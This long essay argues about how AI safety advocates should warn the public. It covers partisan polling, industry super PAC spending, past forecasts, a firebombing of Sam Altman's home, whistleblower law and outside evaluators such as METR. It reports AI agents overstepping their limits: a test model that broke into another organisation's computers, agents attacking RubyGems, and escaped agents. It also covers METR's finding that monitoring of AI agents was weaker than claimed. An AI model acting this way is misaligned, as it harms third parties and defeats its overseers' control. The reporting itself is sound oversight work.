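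The early history is also a poor argument for working quietly. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind through a personal connection, and Altman made his case to Musk in a private email. The atomic scientists' letter to Roosevelt, another private warning, helped start the programme that built the bomb. Private warnings can be especially likely to speed development because they go to people with money and power. An investor or defence minister who learns that AI may become immensely powerful can pay someone to build it, which a voter can't do. Bostrom's book shows that publicity can reach such people too, but publicity also reaches people who might want to stop them.

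Another warning probably speeds the race less now than it did in 2014, because every large technology company and major government already knows that AI is valuable. If a public campaign were certain to bring superintelligence forward by one month but had a 5% chance of winning a two-year delay, the expected delay would be 1.2 months (5% of 24), slightly more than the month lost. If the campaign cut only a week, the same odds would clearly make it worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone could reasonably have kept quiet in 2010 and speak publicly in 2026.

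Competition between countries is now the larger concern. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Warnings about AI's power can strengthen that fear. Racing to build superintelligence looks sensible to an official who hears only that it would let its owner dominate the world. She would see no value in winning the race if she believed that nobody could control it. Campaigners who want to avoid encouraging a race therefore need to explain the loss of control as well as the power, and a vague remark about "transformative" technology may do more harm than a blunt statement about extinction.

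American voters are less eager than their president to race China on AI. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten preferred developing AI carefully to rushing ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters would accept stricter rules even if those rules might let China take the lead. People may answer differently once China has the lead, but for now the public is unlikely to press for a race.

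### How the parties changed places

Many people who prefer quiet work fear that AI safety will divide Americans sharply by party, as climate change has. The essay *Preventing AI safety politicization* argues that American issues become partisan almost by default, and cites public health as a subject that used to be neutral. It says there would be little long-term hope of averting the danger from AI if one party came to oppose every safety measure.

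A later commenter on Richard Ngo's essay on power-seeking, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, makes the stronger claim that, without a different voting system, any issue that gets enough attention will split Americans by party, because they have sorted themselves socially into two parties. On this view, advocates need attention to pass a law but lose one party's support as attention grows.

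The Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) has the longest data series. The table gives the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans 14 points higher |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans 14 points higher |
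| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans 13 points higher |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans 9 points higher |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats 1 point higher |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats 7 points higher |

The parties were further apart in 2021, when few people talked about AI, than in June 2026, which counts against the claim that attention always divides them. But since 2023, opinion does seem to be sorting by party. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties barely changed. If these trends continue, the gap will soon be as wide as it was in 2021, with the parties reversed.

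The safety movement's warnings probably don't explain most of this. All of the Democrats' ten-point rise since 2023 came after the 2024 survey, and Trump, who is close to much of the technology industry, returned to office in January 2025. People also trust the government more when their own party runs it. The Washington Times (2026) cites Pew figures in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. A Democrat who distrusts the administration has a reason to worry about AI even if they have never heard of MIRI. Pew did this survey three months before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have caused the reversal.

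The size of the party gap varies greatly between questions:

| Question, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI industry needs regulatory guardrails (AI Policy Institute, June) | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Prioritise protecting the public interest (Fox News, May) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Require a formal review before release (AI Policy Institute, June) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Coordinate regulation with other countries (Fox News, May) | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |
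| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |

These figures come from Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, the Star-Telegram, Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Labow also reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Republicans and Democrats therefore agree on that aim and on domestic rules, but disagree about the pace of development and international cooperation.

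The disagreement over foreign cooperation is a serious problem for anyone who wants an international ban, because the Senate can approve a treaty only with a two-thirds majority. But the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In an earlier Gallup survey, Republicans were much less keen than Democrats on a broad coalition, but more Republicans wanted to work with allies of some kind than alone.

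Voters also had not firmly associated the issue with either party. In September, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest were split almost evenly among trusting Democrats more, trusting Republicans more and giving other answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of both Democrats and Republicans answered "about the same", compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration.

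The November 2026 midterm elections may have changed that. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and state governors' races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies advertised on AI or the power of technology companies. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, but that preference can't explain so large an increase. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from earlier in 2026, warned that people were starting to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, partly because regulating technology companies sounds left-wing while beating China sounds right-wing.

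Even after a landslide, a party can need the other party's votes. On the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most laws require, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. Hashim still considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, because the defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump and might make Trump more willing to sign. Some conservatives also blamed their party's losses on its alliance with technology companies, so polarisation could weaken as well as grow.

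Private advisers can make good use of the time before an issue becomes partisan, when politicians from both parties can cooperate without their own supporters attacking them. But advisers can't prolong that time, because datacentres and lost jobs bring AI into politics whether or not anyone warns about extinction. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht predicts that AI politics will be "about politics, not AI", which would leave campaigners and advisers with little control over how the parties treat the issue. Laws that both parties pass before AI becomes partisan are probably the best protection.

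### Industry money and the midterms

Leading the Future, the pro-industry network of political funds, began in August 2025, more than a year before the most famous warnings. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state law regulating AI and was running for Congress. The network was fighting a law that would cost its donors money. Publicity affected how the fight went, but the donors would have had the same reason to fight the law if Bores had drafted it after private meetings.

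Advocates of regulation had created a rival network, Public First, with money from AI safety supporters and from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to one of its groups, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares their results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
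| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Bores's race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The pro-industry network appears to have done better, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, although Leading the Future had $34 million in hand. According to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), the contested race where it spent the most was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator it supported lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. Two other Republicans it supported in competitive House races, in North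 Carolina and Montana, also lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

Bores lost his primary in June even though Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival. This shows that safety money can't reliably protect a legislator, but not that the attack advertisements beat him, since other things affect a primary. The attack also provoked opposition inside OpenAI, where staff objected so strongly that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the industry's groups changing tactics after a backlash from both parties.

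One purpose of such spending is to frighten politicians who aren't its targets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of taking political risks on AI safety. That threat is weaker since the November election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI money. The election is probably the best evidence so far that public attention can offset organised opposition, but AI didn't necessarily win it for anyone. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and datacentres at least a major factor in their decision, but voters could name several major factors. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, ranked the war with Iran and its effects at home as the top factor.

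NDTV Profit points out that access to legislators can still help the industry block or dilute a bill. Some of the industry's work has also been hard for voters to see. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Build American AI, an industry group, says it has more than 500,000 supporters, but Transformer found that it had spent at least half a million dollars on ads to recruit them.

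### Accusations of capture and marketing

Opponents also question the motives of people who warn about AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people as part of a strategy of regulatory capture. Regulatory capture happens when companies get regulators to serve their interests, for instance through rules too expensive for small competitors to follow. Sacks was still warning of capture by the top AI companies just after the midterms, according to McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*.

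Anthropic's behaviour makes the accusation of regulatory capture plausible. It has funded a campaign for rules, many of which it would find easy to follow because it already does what they require. But a law can spare the start-ups that capture is supposed to hurt. California's SB 53 exempts small companies from most of its duties, which fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. The useful response to the charge is to check which companies each proposal would burden.

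Critics on the left suspect that companies' warnings about AI are a sales technique, since a company that warns of its product's terrifying power is also advertising that power. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the power of technology companies, asks who benefits from talk of AGI and argues that AGI has become such an abstract and absolute goal that it takes priority over all others. A government that expects superintelligence may also excuse the harms a company causes now.

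Marketing could explain a chief executive's warnings before a share offering, but not those of Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares, or of Yoshua Bengio, who asks researchers to leave the companies. It also doesn't explain why Brockman and Dario Amodei, who both profit from selling frontier models, funded opposite sides in the same election. And a warning can be both profitable and true. The accusation that warnings are marketing is a good reason for campaigners to rely on speakers without shares in AI companies, and to publish who pays them.

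Secrecy would make these suspicions worse. Transformer blames some of the public's distrust on the safety movement's years of closed meetings. To show the result, it quotes a former Biden official, who said that people in Silicon Valley consider effective altruists almost as hostile to business as the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Private influence only postpones the accusation, as press reports on the Washington fellows showed.

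### Forecasts and what became of them

A public warning leaves a record that opponents can check. Here are some predictions, with their dates, by people who worried about AI, people who doubted it, and professional forecasters.

| When | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | A self-improving AI far beyond people in about 2020, and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 | Neither happened |
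| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021 |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | People might misuse its language model GPT-2, so the full version was too risky to release | OpenAI released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| 2021 | Forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt | The best AI would score 12.7% on a test of competition mathematics by mid-2022 | It scored 50.3% |
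| January 2022 | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | No model trained only on text, however large, would learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Language models could answer such questions within about a year |
| February 2022 | Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky | An 8% and at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025 |
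| January 2024 | World Economic Forum | AI-powered misinformation was the world's greatest short-term threat | AI had little effect on that year's American election |

The selection isn't random, so counting the rows won't show which side was right more often. It does suggest that worried people have often been too early about dates and about harm to society. But since about 2021, predictions of AI's abilities have more often been too cautious, even when they came from people who feared it. For example, Yudkowsky, whom critics call an alarmist, thought a gold medal by 2025 unlikely.

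Sceptics and cautious advisers can therefore lose credibility too. An adviser who told a minister in 2021 that AI would struggle with school competition problems for years, perhaps because that forecast sounded sober, was wrong within months. Guarded forecasts reduce the risk of looking foolish if progress is slow but increase it if progress is fast, as it mostly has been.

The misinformation forecast is the clearest case of a false alarm. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* describes the effect of AI tools in 2024 as underwhelming and the same fear in 2026 as exaggerated. Cato generally opposes regulation, but CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes a similar result. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in 2026, yet the election passed without major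 disruption. Experts told CNA that investigators may not have found all the interference and that the lasting damage may be to trust. Some campaigners lead with nearer harms because they seem more believable, but forecasts of these harms can also prove wrong, and much sooner.

A forecast of extinction is unusual because nobody would be alive to take credit if it came true. How much a year without a catastrophe should count against it depends on the forecast, though every such year can look like a failure. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 10%, and each spreads the risk evenly over the decade. The first forecast implies a 50% chance (0.1^0.3) that people survive the first three years, and the second implies a 97% chance (0.9^0.3). Three quiet years are therefore about twice as likely if the second person is right, which is a reason to trust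 the first person somewhat less but almost no reason to doubt the second. Both would object that most of the risk comes late in the decade, when AI is more capable, which makes the early years even less informative.

Listeners rarely do this calculation, and "we could all be dead by 2030" will sound foolish to many of them in 2031. A speaker can limit the damage by giving a probability as well as a date, and by saying in advance what would change her mind. She can also avoid the problem by saying only that companies have no reliable way to control superintelligence, since that claim isn't tied to a date.

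Extreme proposals could also discredit moderate ones. Anton Leicht told Transformer that the safety movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, seems to share the concern. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement, but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

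The dismissal somewhat embarrassed one organisation, but there is little sign that it damaged support for AI rules. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb an illegal datacentre, and voters in both parties still favoured safeguards three years later. Officials might be less forgiving than voters, since they have to decide whose calls to return. An adviser who makes a bad forecast in a private memo avoids public ridicule but loses credibility with the official she most needed to persuade.

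### Violence and despair

The most serious fear is that someone who believes AI will kill everyone will try to kill the people building it. OpenAI's lockdown in late 2025 followed only an alleged threat, but on 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

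Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors say he had threatened to burn the building down and had warned in his writings of "impending extinction". AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges over the device and the damage. His lawyer said he was having a mental health crisis, didn't want to harm anyone, and had publicly called for peaceful measures against the danger from AI. The judge agreed to a mental health evaluation.

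Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many people outside the movement were less troubled, and Transformer quotes social media users joking about the attack and asking how to support the suspect. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama, and police released them while the investigation continued. Hostility to AI executives therefore has sources other than fear of extinction, such as anger at billionaires.

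Attacking the leader of an AI company would not help even if AI would otherwise kill everyone, because the company would replace the leader and the attack would make every peaceful campaigner look dangerous. Campaigners can say this plainly. The higher they put the risk, the more reason they have to do so, because a person who believes that everyone will otherwise die may think that almost anything is justified.

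One alleged attacker, who may have been ill, is too little evidence to estimate how much public warnings increase the risk of violence. Transformer compares warnings about AI with those about climate change. Activists have warned the public for decades that climate change threatens civilisation, and attacks on oil executives haven't increased in proportion. But climate activists usually describe a disaster that people can still limit. Someone who hears that extinction is nearly certain within a few years may see less point in peaceful methods such as petitions.

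Despair is more common than violence, and it also harms the movement, because people who think nothing can help don't write to their representatives. Sherman thinks campaigners now have less need to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference". The Oxford experiment gives him some support, since a hopeful article did most to convince readers that regulation would work. A warning that comes with a meeting to attend or a bill to support gives frightened people something lawful to do.

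A movement that worked only in private would frighten fewer people, at least at first. But people now hear about the danger from AI companies' own leaders and from news of escaped AI agents, and Altman wrote after the attack that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. If the people who understand the risk best speak only to officials, a frightened 20-year-old will still find the warnings, but he will probably find fewer people who can tell him why violence is wrong and what he could do instead.

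## Ways of making public what insiders know

In January 2026, an early version of an Anthropic model broke into another organisation's computers during a test of its hacking skills. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic didn't notice until August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the case. Staff found the missing transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

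The public heard about this break-in on 9 September, eight months after it happened. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, describes a similar delay at OpenAI, whose agents attacked the software repository RubyGems in May, which researchers disclosed only in September. A company that lost control of a much stronger model might have more reason to keep quiet.

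Insiders know more facts like these than outsiders do, but their employers pay them and can fire them, so the public may wonder what they leave out. A middle position is to keep worried researchers inside the companies and give them a lawful way to disclose what they know through a channel outsiders can trust.

### Public statements by serving employees

An employee can tell the public how dangerous she thinks AI is without revealing a trade secret. One argument for doing so is that it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public statement can therefore embolden colleagues who already agreed in private, even if they learn nothing new about AI from it.

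The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act can change what a whole group does. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to 100 researchers who all favour a slowdown. If one will speak out regardless, another once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, all 100 end up speaking. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first speaks. An outsider would see a consensus in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second, although the researchers' opinions about AI are the same in both.

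Something like a chain reaction followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, and thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* calls the resignation the tipping point for a "preference cascade". Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk came first. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed at Anthropic, then vouched for him, writing that Hubinger meant what he said and had worked on these problems since long before there was money in language models. Benton's statement is useful to an outsider who suspects that the warnings are marketing.

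Some safety researchers who still work at AI companies doubt that more public statements would help. Geoffrey Hinton has already warned the public, and a few dozen less famous people may add little. Many of the researchers' colleagues don't want a ban, so outsiders would hear mixed opinions. The researchers also fear that managers would see safety staff as troublemakers and listen to them less about how to train the next model. A company may stop approving interviews for someone who makes an alarming remark, and some companies insist on editing podcasts before they come out. These researchers would rather make their case on internal message boards, where the colleagues they most need to persuade will see it.

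But officials can't read those message boards. Some politicians who hear about the risk of extinction ask whether the experts want to stop or just want more money for research. An employee who says the risk is serious leaves that question unanswered unless she adds that she would like every company, including her own, to stop.

An insider's statement is informative only if she was free to say something else. If colleagues come to expect everyone to call for a halt, some will do so to fit in. Companies would therefore do better to protect any honest statement about risk, including one from an employee who thinks the danger is small.

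The law gives these employees little protection, because most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason. Hubinger's main protection is probably that Anthropic would look terrible if it fired its head of alignment science for voicing concerns about alignment, and a junior engineer can't count on the same protection.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, unless they have signed an agreement not to. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

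OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known the company had threatened to do so, and OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. That summer Anthropic acknowledged using similar terms in some severance agreements and said it wouldn't enforce them against people with safety concerns. While such terms were in force, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were quiet because they were content or because they had agreed not to criticize the company.

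On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them were anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

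- A company won't forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding money that someone has earned.
- Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Current and former staff can also raise concerns with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- If other routes have failed, the company won't retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risk.

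A company has reason to resist the last principle, because an employee could decide for herself that the other routes had failed. But without it, managers can keep evidence of danger secret by calling it confidential. A clear rule about what staff may tell an outside evaluator might also have protected both sides when OpenAI fired three safety researchers over alleged leaks in autumn 2026.

### What the law protects

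California's SB 53 made some of these requests law from January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. The same protections cover reports of violations of SB 53. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

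If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports at least once a quarter.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably wouldn't have qualified, although an engineer who trains a model may be the first to see it do something alarming. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

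SB 53 mostly moves information from companies to officials. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the public has no right to see individual reports. The office and the attorney general must publish anonymised summaries starting in 2027, so it is too early to say how many employees have used the law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would cover more people. It would protect contractors as well as employees, whatever their role, and let them report serious dangers to Congress and regulators even if nobody had broken a law. Companies couldn't avoid it by having staff waive their rights. Like SB 53, it would protect people much less if they went directly to the public.

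### What companies publish about themselves

A company can also publish its own account of the danger. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have undetected severe misalignment, meaning dangerous aims their developers didn't intend. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than its staff believe.

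Some of what Anthropic disclosed was embarrassing. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, describes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Outsiders would have been unlikely to discover either by using the finished product. But Anthropic chose what to disclose, and its own staff judged how much it mattered.

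David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI shows another limit of company reports. He had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch. When he left in autumn 2026, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that they needed to change their culture as well as their rules. thezvi thought his last report was already alarming to anyone who read it closely. Most readers will not read a long technical document closely, and they had no way to know what its lead writer thought of the company.

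### Benton's move to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic to join METR, an outside evaluator that checks such claims. He thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and that engineers could build the technical means to do it. He is more pessimistic about politics, because he doubts that people will support restraint while the most advanced work is invisible to them, and because companies that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust lawsuits. On this argument, disclosure has to come before a slowdown, because voters can't ask the government to limit something they don't know is happening.

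Benton wants the public to demand that companies:

- disclose more about how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself
- follow stricter rules for reporting safety incidents and near misses
- produce safety frameworks that meet a minimum standard
- let independent assessors verify that they meet it.

SB 53 lets developers decide much of what their safety frameworks contain. Its incident rules also leave out many near misses. For example, a model escaping a test without harming anyone could be an excellent warning but not trigger a report. The evidence of progress towards self-improving AI is in unreleased models and private data, so someone independent has to examine them inside the companies.

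METR had been trying to do this for years with much less access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on informal tests before release, but had no formal arrangement that guaranteed access. It also quotes an earlier statement that nobody could reliably judge GPT-4's dangerous abilities until evaluators had tested the final version and done their own additional training on it. By early 2026 METR had persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a joint assessment of whether their internal AI agents might go rogue, which it published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

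### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Dario Amodei's September plan went further. It would give the evaluators desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. Infobae reports that Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank supervisor represents a regulator that can order the bank to change, and she normally keeps her findings confidential. An embedded evaluator can publish her findings but can't order changes, so her work changes a company only if its leaders, or people with power over them, read it and act.

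On 18 September, Anthropic named its first partner for embedded evaluation: Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

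The right to publish was the hardest part. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence a few weeks earlier. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. One of the people said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

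A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

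Other evaluators have to earn those terms. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only METR has the highest level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has the lowest level while it reviews one chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

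OpenAI has let outsiders in for at least one narrower task. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, according to an October report that METR lists. They found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. Such testing is useful, but evaluators can't see what the company does after they leave.

### What METR found, and what it could not show

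METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report that autumn. Neither came from the new arrangement, and the terms differed considerably.

| Work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk, 20 October | The internal version of the risk report | Anything; it could also veto publication |
| Review and study of automated AI research, 5 November | Internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff interviews | Any information that wasn't already public |
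| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Narrowly defined sensitive information |

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

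This conclusion is more worrying than "low risk" suggests. If the models are safe because they lack certain abilities, the case for their safety weakens as they become more capable. An outsider who read only the company's summary could easily have missed that.

Anthropic made no redactions to this review, but it had already withheld examples from the public version of its own report. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore learn that the withheld examples are unfavourable and roughly what they concern, which is far more than they would learn from a redaction alone. They still can't judge whether METR interpreted the examples correctly.

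For the much larger November work, METR spent about eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the change to AI. Staff using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gathered those estimates partly from informal polls, and people often judge such effects poorly.

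Outsiders would have struggled to establish the acceleration from released products. thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that one of them was an unusual jump and that progress was otherwise normal. Adding the unreleased models made that argument untenable. METR's own team hadn't expected such a large acceleration, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing something similar. People who had discounted the companies' claims took them more seriously once METR had checked them.

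In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. A second opinion is especially valuable here because a company that both sets a threshold and decides when it has been crossed has an incentive to decide late.

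METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but this time Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. In uncutnews.ch's German translation of the study, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

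### The price of letting people look

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good argument, and campaigners who want AI to slow down should take it seriously. Unfortunately, a company with something to hide could make the same argument, and METR can't prove to readers that this isn't the case here without showing them the evidence. A government office with security clearance and no stake in the company could settle such disputes, if Congress created one.

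Thieves and spies could also steal companies' secrets from evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk will grow as evaluators gain access to more companies. One precaution under discussion, according to Reuters, would stop evaluators at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. Another would have company employees watch evaluators work, which could defeat the purpose of METR's request to interview staff in private.

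METR takes no fee from AI companies but still depends on them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund METR, while companies provide access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without any one company's goodwill, but it couldn't do this kind of work without access. Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest because Anthropic will pay it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

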